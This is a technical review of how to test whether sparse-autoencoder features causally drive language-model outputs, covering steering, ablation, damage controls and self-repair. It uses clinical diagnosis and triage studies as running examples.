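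Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of models and SAEs. The gradient predictions closely matched the effects of steering by small amounts. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the sign correctly in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a probe. The probe did worse than chance, possibly because it reads only the last token and so predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that an observational method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability from 0.349 to 0.403.

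*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports a compatible result from experiments with several steering methods and tasks, in which choosing the latents with the highest correlation scores did not give the best steering.

### Side effects on other concepts

Amplifying a feature may evoke other concepts besides the intended one. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, studied this using artificial sentences in which they controlled the voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations that about 382,000 of these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

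Judged by correlation, the latents looked well separated. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over several latents. The researchers then took the latent that correlated best with each value of a concept, such as "science" or "past tense", and steered it to five times its highest activation in the training data. Probes on the model's final layer measured what changed. They defined selectivity as

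selectivity = change in the target / sum of the changes in the values of all other concepts

with every change counted as positive. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE, the model and how strongly the concepts were correlated in the training data. At 0.25, the unrelated values together change four times as much as the target. Since the sum covers seven to nine values, each of them changes about half as much as the target on average.

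When Mueller and colleagues steered two latents at once, the result almost exactly matched the sum of their separate effects, which suggests that the latents weren't interfering with each other. Yet each latent had broad effects by itself. Showing that two features don't interact therefore doesn't show that either affects only one concept.

The selectivity scores come from very strong steering and from probes instead of generated text, so gentler steering might affect fewer unrelated concepts. The scores still suggest that clinical steering experiments could be hard to interpret. Amplifying a "pregnancy" latent could raise a model's estimate of hypertension risk by making the patient seem pregnant, or just younger or female. The risk estimate alone wouldn't distinguish these, so a researcher would also need to track age, sex and other likely concepts during the same steering run.

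A latent's effect can also change from one context to another. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, studied this by removing latents instead of amplifying them. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts, each time recording the changes in the scores of all vocabulary tokens as a vector. They then tested whether a latent's vectors pointed the same way.

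Across three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the researchers had enough data to analyze 10,632 latents connected with facts about cities and countries. Only 25 had a single consistent direction of effect. About 19% had effects that varied within a small number of directions or showed some weaker regularity, and most of the rest had no clear pattern. Of 239 latents that were reliably active when the model copied words, applied rules or translated, only three had a consistent direction. This makes sense for a latent that supports copying, which should promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A clinical latent for "family history of" might similarly promote a different disease in every note.

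These results may overstate the problem for a yes-or-no question. Hoang and colleagues compared effects on the entire vocabulary, but a latent could consistently favor "Yes" over "No" even if its effects on thousands of other tokens varied. Reporting the effect on each note as well as the average would show whether it does.

### Clinical concept centers

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest clinical steering study so far. It tested eleven open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, including three with extra medical training. It used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, labelled with codes from ICD-9, a standard classification of diseases. The researchers grouped each patient's main diagnosis code into one of 17 broad chapters, such as circulatory or respiratory disease.

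To build a direction for a chapter, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens in each note and ran the result through an SAE. They then subtracted the average latent activations of notes outside the chapter from those of notes inside it and decoded the difference:

v = W_dec · (average f inside the chapter − average f outside it)

A "concept center" is therefore a weighted combination of many latents, chosen using diagnosis labels. Single latents also separated the chapters well on held-out notes, with the best reaching an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models.

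For the steering test, the prompt contained the discharge summary and listed the 17 chapters as options A to Q. The researchers added the direction for the patient's true chapter at the last token, just before the answer. They tried every layer and a range of strengths on half the notes, then measured the best combination on the other half. Four controls repeated the test with one thing changed:

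- directions built after shuffling the diagnosis labels
- the direction for a wrong chapter
- random directions of the same size
- the direction that most directly raises the score of the correct answer letter

The last control addresses the second route in the stroke example. In Qwen3-8B, the chapter directions were almost perpendicular to the answer-letter directions, and adding the letter direction did not reproduce the effect. Adding the chapter direction therefore probably did not push the model toward a letter directly. It could still have done so indirectly, if the remaining layers converted the chapter direction into a letter without otherwise changing how the model interprets the case.

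The table shows results for six of the eleven models. The last column subtracts the average effect of the random directions.

| Model | Probability of the correct letter | Change with steering | Change beyond random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 0.422 | +0.069 | +0.094 |
| II-Medical-8B | 0.111 | +0.078 | +0.064 |
| Gemma-3-4B-pt | 0.099 | +0.006 | +0.041 |
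| MedGemma-4B-it | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all eleven models causally use their concept centers. The results are fairly good evidence of sufficiency for the Qwen family, but weaker evidence for the Gemma family. The confidence intervals for two Gemma models include zero, and for two Gemma models the chapter direction did no better than random ones. Gemma-3-4B-pt's +0.041 in the last column can also mislead, because it comes mostly from random directions lowering the correct letter's probability by 0.035, while the chapter direction itself barely raised it. The Gemma models might respond more to stronger steering, since all six did best at the highest strength tried and at least one has much larger activations than the Qwen models.

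The largest change in the study occurred in II-Medical-8B, which gave the same letter for about 98% of notes without steering. Its activations separated the chapters very well, but its answers hardly depended on them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues interpret this as intact clinical knowledge with a damaged connection to the output, which steering partly repairs. If they are right, this case shows why steering doesn't establish that a model ordinarily uses a direction, since the direction could drive the correct answer in a model that was not using the information to choose its answers.

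The effect of steering depended more on the layer where it was applied than on how well the concept could be read there. In Qwen3-8B, the chapters were about equally separable at most layers, but the difference between the weakest and strongest steering was 0.283 at some layers and 0.022 at others.

The task also has problems. The summaries still included the section that states the discharge diagnosis, so the models could classify that diagnosis without inferring it from the rest of the summary. The published prompt also pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong range of codes. For example, it lists circulatory disease as 460–519, which are the codes for respiratory disease. If the models were given this prompt, part of steering's effect may have been to help them choose between a chapter name and a conflicting code range.

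In a second experiment, three models each wrote free-text diagnoses for 1,624 notes, with the true chapter's direction added at every token. The share naming the correct chapter rose by 1.1, 2.3 and 1.2 percentage points. Adding random directions didn't raise this share, and adding a wrong chapter's direction lowered it. This is better evidence that the directions carry clinical meaning, because a push toward an answer letter couldn't produce these results. But the gains were small, and one was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). In Qwen3-8B, the net gain of about 18 notes came from roughly 46 that became correct and 28 that became wrong.

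In both experiments, the researchers had to know the correct chapter to choose the direction. They argue that a hospital often has such information because it knows which department is using the model. But a patient in a cardiology department can have a main diagnosis from another chapter, and the direction chosen for the department could then make the answer worse.

### What the clinicians preferred

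According to the same paper's abstract, the activation of concept centers predicts what clinicians prefer. This part of the study involved no steering. Qwen3.5-27B answered orthopedic questions with no assigned role, with a matching specialist role, and with a role from another specialty. A senior orthopedic resident and a medical student compared the answers without knowing which was which. The researchers had predicted that the raters would prefer the answer for which the musculoskeletal direction was more active during generation.

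Excluding ties, the prediction was right in 55.7% of 194 judgments, not significantly better than chance (p = 0.13). It was right in 66% of judgments for the half of pairs with the larger differences in activation, and in 76% for the top quarter. The planned analysis covered only overall agreement and agreement by type of comparison, so these increases are best treated as a hypothesis for another study. The significance tests also assume that the judgments are independent, but there were only 38 cases and both raters judged the same answers.

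Even a reliable correlation between musculoskeletal activation and the raters' preference would have a simple explanation in the topic of the answers. A model told to act as a hematologist wrote about blood diseases in response to orthopedic questions, and the raters complained. Such an answer would probably have low musculoskeletal activation because it is about blood diseases. The activation could then predict the raters' preference without contributing to the quality of the answer. Steering the direction up and down and having clinicians rate the results would test whether it contributes.

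### Steering compared with simpler methods

For changing what a model writes, some easier methods outperform ordinary SAE steering on AxBench. Prompting has a large lead, and LoRA and difference-in-means steering also score higher on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights for each concept, scored 0.602. Difference-in-means steering, which adds the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.322. Better selection of latents closes much of SAE steering's gap with LoRA, but not its gap with prompting.

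In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partially defend SAEs. They labelled latents by matching them to the tags users give posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and chose a steering strength for each latent. The scores were close to LoRA's but below prompting's. Because the method keeps only the 50 best matches between latents and tags in each dataset, the result shows that some latents steer well, but it is less helpful to someone who needs a particular concept, such as preeclampsia, and finds no good match.

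Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that SAE-based directions worked better than the raw difference in average activations in three Qwen-family models, the reverse of AxBench's ranking. In Qwen3-8B, the best results were +0.038 for the SAE-based directions and +0.003 for the raw difference. But they built their SAE directions from labelled notes and many latents, so both methods used labels, while AxBench tested single latents.

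In the same study, telling a model that it was a specialist in the patient's true area raised its accuracy on the 17-chapter task by 2.9 to 11.2 percentage points in ten models. Steering raised the probability of the correct letter by at most 7.8 points. Accuracy and probability are not directly comparable, but one sentence in the prompt seems to have helped at least as much as adding a direction at the best layer and strength.

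These rankings don't show whether a model uses a latent on ordinary notes. A latent can score well on AxBench because it promotes the right words, even if clinical text rarely activates it. One that scores badly because it only detects a concept can still carry part of that concept's effect on a diagnosis.

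## How can a feature's effect be told from damage to the model?

A perturbation can change a model's answers by damaging the model, even if the concept on the latent's label plays no part. Suppose a model answers "Yes" to "Is the patient at risk of a stroke?" for 5% of notes. A perturbation that damages the model so much that it picks "Yes" or "No" at random will raise this to 50%. A researcher who had steered with an "atrial fibrillation" latent could mistake the 45-point rise for evidence of a clinical association.

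Damage can also make a latent seem to mediate part of an effect. If the logit difference is 1.5 for the Black version of a note and 1.0 for the white version, the racial gap is 0.5. If ablating a latent halves every logit difference, the gap falls to 0.25. Half the effect of race would then seem to pass through that latent, although the ablation did nothing specific to race. A researcher can detect this by checking an unrelated effect, such as that of adding a fever to the note, which would also halve.

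### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

One common source of damage is an off-distribution activation, which can occur without any extreme value. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a geometric argument. Suppose a model's activations on ordinary inputs fill a disc of radius r around zero. One input produces the point (r, 0) and another produces (0, r). Patching the second point's second coordinate into the first point gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the center, or 41% farther than the disc's edge. Each coordinate has an ordinary value, but the two values never occur together on ordinary inputs. With enough patches, activations can also land outside nearly any other shape, except a box whose sides are parallel to the coordinate axes.

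The researchers also measured this in real language models. They patched along the average difference between two groups of inputs and along directions found by distributed alignment search, and they replaced activations with SAE reconstructions. In each case, the changed activations were further from ordinary activations than samples of ordinary activations were from each other.

They stress that leaving the ordinary range doesn't make the results wrong. It is harmless to most claims if the change doesn't affect later layers. It also matters less for a claim that a vector can control a diagnosis than for a claim that the model uses the feature on ordinary notes.

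### The error that the SAE adds

When researchers ablate a latent and pass on the SAE's reconstruction, as Ahsan and Wallace did, the total change to the activation is

x′ − x = (x̂ − x) − f_i·d_i

The term in parentheses is the reconstruction error, which is unrelated to removing latent i and can be larger than the other term. The SAE apparently used in the smaller model leaves about a quarter of the variance unexplained, so its error is about half as large (√0.25) as an activation's typical distance from the average.

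Suppose the logit difference is 2.0 with the original activation, 1.6 with the reconstruction, and 1.5 with the reconstruction and the latent ablated. Ablating the latent accounts for only 0.1 of the total drop, and replacing the activation with its reconstruction accounts for the other 0.4. Without the run that uses the reconstruction alone, a researcher could attribute the full 0.5 to the latent. She can also avoid this error by subtracting the latent's contribution from the original activation.

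### Does the unusual state produce the answer?

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* includes a toy network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. The network has three hidden units and classifies an input as A if any of them is active. One kind of class-A input activates the first unit, and another kind activates the second. Class-B inputs activate none of the units, and no ordinary input activates the third.

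The researchers took two kinds of class-B input and added a vector, the average difference between the classes, which changed the answer to A for both. The vector activated the first unit on one kind of input, as a real class-A input can, but only the third unit on the other. The same vector at the same strength therefore worked through an ordinary pathway in one case and a normally unused pathway in the other, and the answers alone don't show which pathway produced them.

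A possible remedy is to move the perturbed activation to the nearest mixture of real class-A activations. In the toy network, this switches off the third unit, and the answer returns to B. But it also removes the effect on the input that had used the ordinary unit, because both inputs end up halfway between the two kinds of class-A activation, and the network doesn't classify that midpoint as A.

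Researchers searching for a direction can also penalize candidates whose patches produce activations far from real ones with the intended values. On synthetic data, this penalty reduced a measure of distance from ordinary activations from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. The researchers who tested it warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway.

Liu and Chen's experiments with planted pathways support that warning. On the pronoun task, two common measures of distance from ordinary activations did worse than guessing at identifying the successes that depended on a planted pathway (AUROC 0.21 to 0.46). These successes tended to be closer to ordinary activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was often enough to change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism needed a larger one.

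Their alternative is to examine the later layers. They record the range of each later unit in ordinary runs that gave the same answer, then repeat the intervention while holding every unit within its range. If the intervention produces a positive logit difference L, their score is

(L − L_held) / typical size of an ordinary logit difference

with negative results counted as zero. In the invented model with a race feature r and a cocaine feature c, steering r to 4 raises the logit from −1 to 5 through a term that is zero on every note. Holding that term at zero brings the logit back to −1. Ordinary logits in that model are 1 or −1, so the score is (5 + 1)/1 = 6, which correctly shows that the effect depends on activity no note produces.

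The test identified wrong-mechanism successes with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways drove individual units outside their ordinary range. When each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations did better on some tasks but no better than chance on others. A high score is therefore a good reason to distrust an intervention, but a low one is only weak evidence that it worked through the right mechanism. Liu and Chen tested patching and directions found by search, not SAE latents.

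### One latent, three latents and random directions

A simpler approach is to compare a latent's effect with the effects of other perturbations of the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) made this comparison in three small chat models in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. Their tasks, none of them clinical, were introspective questions, such as what fascinates the model, and practical requests for a tomato soup recipe, an explanation of a car engine and instructions for changing a flat tyre.

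The experiments applied steering at every token, using directions scaled to length one. A negative strength pushes the model away from the latent's direction. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, whose activations on the prompts are typically about 1,600 in length.

They began by steering with one latent at several strengths. Its label was "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". At each strength, the model gave 96 answers to questions about its identity:

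| Strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

At +500, the disclaimers disappeared and the model began to write about contemplation and the nature of thought. Amplifying the latent shouldn't remove disclaimers if it simply promotes them. A researcher who tested only −1000 would have thought the label was correct.

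A similar latent in Gemma-2-2B gave a clearer result. Steering it at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% of answers and made every answer use "we", while the text stayed as varied as usual. A dose curve can also mislead. With another Qwen latent, words related to its label nearly vanished at +1000, but only because 89% of the answers had become loops or gibberish.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then steered with three latents together, labelled philosophy of mind, self-disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one at −500 left the practical answers intact. Suppressing all three at −500 made the model write recipes that had a normal layout but meaningless codes, such as "Vc. 100+", in place of some content.

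This seems to show that the model needs at least one of the three latents. But three directions added together also push harder than one. Their sum has a length of 1.91, so a joint strength of 500 amounts to a push of about 955. The fairer comparison is with one latent at −1000, and with random directions at the same strength:

| Perturbation | Activation length, relative to before | Cosine with original activation | Answers with placeholder text | Word variety, relative to unsteered |
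|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy latent, −1000 | 1.57 | 0.64 | 1 of 90 | 0.65 |
| Three latents, −500 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 7 of 72 | 0.56 |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 1.58 | 0.64 | 6 of 2,400 | 0.65 |

The three perturbations change the length of the activations by similar amounts and turn them by the same angle, about 50 degrees. Yet placeholder text appeared in 9.7% of the answers under the joint perturbation and 0.25% of those under the random one. Three of the six random cases were false alarms, such as "fiscal year (FY)". A perturbation of this size and angle therefore doesn't usually produce placeholder text.

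Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also tried suppressing five other sets of three latents that were active on practical text and had nearly the same combined length. None of the 360 resulting answers contained placeholder text. This makes it less likely that suppressing any three active latents would have the same effect, but five sets are not many. If all six sets were equally likely to produce the most placeholder text, the original one would come first by chance one time in six. The seven cases of placeholder text from suppressing the original three latents together also came from only three prompts, and the difference from suppressing the single latent (1 of 90) could be due to chance.

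In Qwen, the random directions also damaged the output. They reduced word variety by about a third, and a standard check for broken text flagged 8.5% of answers steered with them, compared with about 4% for the latents. The contrast was clearer in Gemma and went the other way, where joint steering broke 21 of 36 practical answers and random directions of matching size broke 2 of 120.

If a clinical latent changes a diagnosis more than random directions do, the size of the push alone doesn't explain the change. But pushing in the latent's direction may still damage the model in ways that random directions don't. For example, suppressing latents about philosophy and wonder damaged soup recipes in a way that random directions rarely did, even though those latents have no obvious connection to soup. A random control therefore needs to be combined with tests on unrelated tasks.

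### Broken text that passes the checks

The standard check that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used flags an answer if it has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word at least six times in a row, or contains at least 21 identical characters in a row. It misses text that keeps repeating the same phrases. When they amplified the three latents at +500, the check flagged none of the practical answers, although word variety (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) had fallen to 0.35 of its usual level.

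Perplexity can be misleading too, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Steering one latent turned the model's answers into strings of single words separated by commas. The unsteered model's average surprisal per token was 0.41 for these strings, not much higher than the 0.33 for normal text. The change from disclaimers to contemplation raised the average almost sevenfold, even though at least some of those answers were fluent. Ahsan and Wallace relied on perplexity to choose a steering strength for the race study, a check that would not reliably have excluded repetitive text.

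Damage is hard to see in a yes-or-no answer, because a badly damaged model can still produce the word "Yes". A researcher can also ask the steered model to summarize the note, then check the summary for repetition and errors. She can also measure how much probability the model gives to words other than "Yes" and "No". If that probability rises sharply, the model may no longer be answering the question.

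### Comparing the target with everything else

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reduces the comparison between intended and unintended effects to one number. Its toy model compresses 32 known features into eight dimensions and then reconstructs them, representing 22 of them well. For each of the 22, the audit finds the SAE latent with the best-matching direction and ablates it on inputs where only that feature is present:

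ablation specificity = drop in the feature's own output / average change in the other outputs

A value near 1 suggests general damage. The median was about 169 in a well-trained SAE and zero in a deliberately poor one. A rerun that removed sources of randomness in the training software gave medians of 134 and 68, so the numbers depend heavily on the particular SAE.

For a clinical model, the denominator could be the average change across a set of unrelated questions. Suppose ablating a latent changes the logit difference for gestational hypertension by 0.30. If the logit differences for 20 questions on topics such as fractures and eyesight change by 0.02 on average, the ratio is 15. If they change by 0.25, the ratio is only 1.2, and the latent's label probably describes the ablation's effect poorly. The toy model's values can't be used as a standard here, because nobody knows exactly which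 of a clinical model's answers should stay the same.

A ratio of zero can mean that the latent was never active when its feature was present, so ablating it could not change anything. This was true of 17 of the 22 matched latents in the poor SAE. The audit therefore records both each latent's effect and how often the latent is active. Most of the features matched to those 17 latents had not passed the test for a good match, although the audit's abstract says they had. In the rerun, 18 features passed, and three of their latents were never active.

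The audit's first steering code could miss a feature's effect because it pushed every latent in the positive direction. The matching procedure had ignored signs, since a latent can lie along the same line as a feature but point in the opposite direction. In a test model with a weight of −0.82 and outputs that could not fall below zero, a positive push gave max(0, −0.82) = 0, the same output as no push. A negative push would have given 0.82. The audit's tests caught the error, and the corrected code requires the researcher to specify a sign.

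Clinical experiments can hide an effect in the same way. If a model already gives "Yes" a probability of 0.001, steering it further toward "No" will barely change that probability, even if the logits change a lot. Steering in both directions helps reveal the effect, as does measuring the logit difference, which has no floor at zero.

### Does the effect survive new wording?

An effect that passes these checks on one set of prompts may still depend on how those prompts are worded. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage procedure that tests for this separately. A researcher first states what she expects to find and what would count as success. She then extracts candidate features, perturbs them, repeats the tests under changed conditions, and measures how well the features work as monitors in a practical setting.

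Munigety tried all five stages on GPT-2 small, using the task of identifying which of two people in a sentence receives something. An SAE trained on 2,000 such sentences produced latents that responded to particular names. Ablating one of these latents lowered the logit difference by an average of 0.67 when the name it responded to was the correct answer, and had almost no effect on other sentences, which is good evidence against general damage.

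Ablating 15 of the latents together left the model correct on 98% of sentences. Munigety concludes that the model has other ways to do the task. That may be true, but the test is weaker than it sounds because each latent matters mainly for its own name, so probably only one or so of the 15 is relevant to any given sentence.

Rewording the sentences left the latents strongly active but reduced the average effect of ablating one from 0.89 to 0.42. The model could still do the task, and an attention head that carries much of the computation kept nearly all of its effect. A latent's activity on new text therefore doesn't show that it still affects the answer. On eight names that were not in the SAE's training data, the most active latent was always one of three others, not one of the ten that had looked most important.

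A clinical researcher could have the same problem with notes from another hospital. She should repeat the perturbation on those notes, even if the latent is active on the same kinds of patients.

Munigety's last stage is closer to an illustration than a test. The latents achieved a perfect AUROC as monitors, but only at separating sentences where the name was the answer from sentences that didn't contain the name. The estimated savings from using the monitors depend on assumed values for the cost and frequency of errors. The other stages have some experimental support, but only from one small model on one narrow task.

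### Seven controls

The studies above suggest the following controls for a clinical perturbation experiment:

| Control | Procedure | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random latent | Perturb other latents that are active on the same notes | Changing any active latent has this effect |
| Matched direction | Push in random directions that change the activations' length and angle by the same amounts | Any push of this size has this effect |
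| Reconstruction only | Pass on the SAE's reconstruction without changing a latent | The SAE's error changed the answer |
| Dose curve | Test several strengths in both directions, including values found in real notes, and check the text at each | The effect appears only at extreme strengths or when the model breaks down |
| Unrelated task | Ask questions that the concept should not affect, in the same format | The perturbation favors "Yes" or makes the model less decisive in general |
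| Held-out patients | Choose the latent on some patients and test it on others, preferably from another hospital | The latent fits accidents of the original notes or their wording |
| Strength chosen on another outcome | Choose the strength by how reliably the model names the concept, then test the diagnosis | The result is the largest effect that a search could find |

In an ablation test, the random latents have to be active, because setting an inactive latent to zero does nothing. Their activations should also be similar in size to those of the latent under study. In a steering test, the researcher should search for a good strength for the random directions in the same way as for the latent. Otherwise, the latent gets more chances to produce a large effect.

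The number of random latents or directions matters more than the number of notes tested with each. If the clinical latent were no different from 19 random ones, it would still have the largest effect one time in 20. With four random ones, it would do so one time in five, even if the researcher ran every latent on 10,000 notes.

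## Why can a strongly associated feature do nothing when perturbed?

Suppose a latent is active on nearly every note that mentions a concept, but ablating it doesn't change a single answer. The model may simply not use the latent. Several other explanations predict the same null result, though, and each calls for a different test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature carries the same information | Ablate the feature together with each other candidate in turn | One pair has a much larger effect than its members have alone |
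| Later layers compensate | Ablate the feature while holding later components at their original values | The answer now changes |
| The researcher chose the wrong layer or token | Patch the whole residual stream there from a matched note | Even this has no effect |
| The perturbation was too small or never took effect | Compare the logits with and without it, then try a much larger change | The logits are identical, or only the larger change matters |
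| The sample was too small or the measure too coarse | Calculate a confidence interval and measure the logit difference | The interval includes effects large enough to matter |

If none of these explanations applies, the model probably doesn't use the feature on notes like the ones tested. The race study found weak effects when it ablated race latents on real notes, but it ruled out only some of these explanations.

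It is easy to perturb a feature at the wrong token. In the triage study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, the medical latents were inactive at the last token of the multiple-choice prompt, so ablating them there would do nothing, even if they contributed earlier in the prompt. Similarly, if a note mentions a condition in five places, ablating the condition's latent at one of them leaves the other four mentions intact.

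Yes-or-no answers make small effects easy to miss. Suppose a model fails to recognize 79 emergencies, and its logit differences on them are spread evenly between −4 and 0. A perturbation that raises every logit difference by 0.1 would correct only the cases between −0.1 and 0, which is about two of the 79, and there is a 14% chance that it would correct none. Measuring the logit differences would reveal the effect in every case.

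### Two features that can replace each other

The following invented model has two features, r1 and r2, that are both 1 on every note that mentions a concept and 0 on every other note:

logit = −1 + 2·max(r1, r2)

| Perturbation on a note that mentions the concept | r1 | r2 | Logit | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Ablate r1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| Ablate r2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
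| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | −1 | 27% |

Removing both features lowers the logit by 2, but removing either alone does nothing, as in one of Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuits.

Ablation can also understate a feature's role when the overlap is partial. If r1 is 1 and r2 is 0.8, the output depends only on r1, because r1 is larger. But ablating r1 lowers the logit by just 0.4, since r2 then determines the output, so the researcher would attribute only a fifth of the effect to r1.

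Adding a feature can reveal an effect that removing it hides. On a note that doesn't mention the concept, raising r1 from 0 to 1 raises the logit by 2. r1 reaches 1 on ordinary notes, so this result doesn't depend on setting it to an extreme value. Holding later components at their original values while removing r1 would not reveal the effect here, because r2 was already 1 and doesn't change when r1 is removed.

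Features in a real model could overlap like this for several reasons. An SAE may split a concept across latents, or the model may store a copy of the information at another token. The part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct may also contain a copy, which ablating latents would not remove.

Finding the partner is harder than removing it. A dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 128 million pairs. But once a researcher suspects r1, she can remove it and then test each of the others, which takes about 16,000 comparisons. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, developed this idea for attention heads. Their score for a component u, given a set S that the researcher has already removed, is

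growth = size of u's ablation effect with S removed − size of u's ablation effect in the intact model

Ablating r2 in the invented model has no effect while r1 is present, but lowers the logit by 2 once r1 is gone. Ablating an irrelevant feature has no effect in either condition. Gong and colleagues prove that some backup components cannot be distinguished from irrelevant ones in the intact model, even using each component's activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

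### Does the rest of the model compensate?

A backup can also become more active when another component fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair after ablating single attention heads in several model families. The repair varied greatly between prompts. It was often incomplete but sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Rushing and Nanda traced some of the repair to a normalization step that rescales the residual stream, and some to small sets of neurons.

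The best-documented case is in GPT-2 small, on the same two-name task that Munigety used. Three attention heads write the correct name, and earlier research had identified eight others as backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, the logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by another 0.57, so their extra contribution had been offsetting part of the loss.

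The growth score identified the eight backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40. The score therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on the amount of damage.

Ranking heads by co-activation found the backups almost as well (0.93). But removing the top eight heads on that list, along with the main three, poorly reproduced the effect of removing the real backups. The resulting logit difference missed the target by 1.79 on average, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads and 0.99 for the heads with the highest growth scores. So heads that are active together are reasonable candidates for backups, but a researcher still has to remove them to learn what they do.

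It is unclear how well the growth score would work on clinical latents. Gong and colleagues tested it on whole attention heads, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12 across four kinds of mechanism.

### Backups or counterweights?

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that apparent repair usually comes from counterweights, which respond to the ablated component in the same way before and after the ablation. It disputes the idea that components switch on to repair the model.

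Suppose a feature adds 3 to the logit, and a later component subtracts a third of whatever the feature adds, leaving a net contribution of 2. If a researcher ablates the feature, the later component subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. The later component follows the same rule before and after the ablation, even though it looks as if something repaired a third of the damage.

To test this, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually instead of deleting it. They used pairs of true and false statements and asked four language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a verdict. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the effect of a statement's truth on the verdict. They then moved those neurons along a scale λ, where 1 is the original value, −1 is the value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. If later components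 switch on only after a failure, their contributions should stay flat at first and then rise. If they are counterweights, the contributions should follow a sloping line:

contribution = constant + γ·λ

A negative γ means that the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ also predicted the contributions at values between them fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that another smooth curve might also fit. They studied only this task in these four models, apart from a test of heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names. Seven of the ten heads they could test there followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

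These results are compatible with the backups' rise from 0.57 to 1.68, because a component can help with the task in the intact model and help more as the main signal weakens. Two measurements can't show whether its contribution switched on suddenly or rose linearly, since a line fits any two points.

The scale also shows why repair might vary so much between prompts, since zero ablation is a much larger intervention on some pairs than on others. Suppose a feature is 4 on one version of a note and 2 on the other. Setting it to 3 would remove the difference between the versions, and setting it to 2 would reverse it. Setting it to 0 goes well past that reversal, to λ = −3. If the values were 4 and −4, setting the feature to 0 would remove the difference exactly.

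If ablating a feature changes nothing because a backup takes over, the feature may still supply the answer on ordinary notes. If the ablation changes nothing because a simple counterweight completely offsets it, the counterweight must also cancel the feature's effect on ordinary notes, leaving no net effect on the answer.

### A good probe and many missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report a clinical null result. They tested whether changing a model's activations could correct its mistakes in triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. Of their 400 cases, 144 included a hazard, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a general-purpose model, read each case and wrote a free-text response. The hazard counted as detected if a keyword search found a phrase such as "call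 911" or "call your doctor" in the response.

By this measure, the model detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a probe trained on its activations at layer 23 distinguished hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge of the hazards but often fails to act on it, a gap they put at 53 percentage points.

That number is an AUROC minus a detection rate, and the two are different quantities. A fairer comparison uses the probe's accuracy, which was 96.25%, or 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if every error were a missed hazard, the probe would have detected 90% of the hazards.

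The keyword search also underestimated the model's performance. The model was told that a care coordinator had shared the patient's message, so it often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the search missed. Also, 21 of the hazards were privacy problems, for which a good response might contain none of the keywords. When the researchers refined the search, the detection rate rose to 73%. The study therefore overstates the gap between the probe and the responses, though the gap is still at least 17 points with the refined search.

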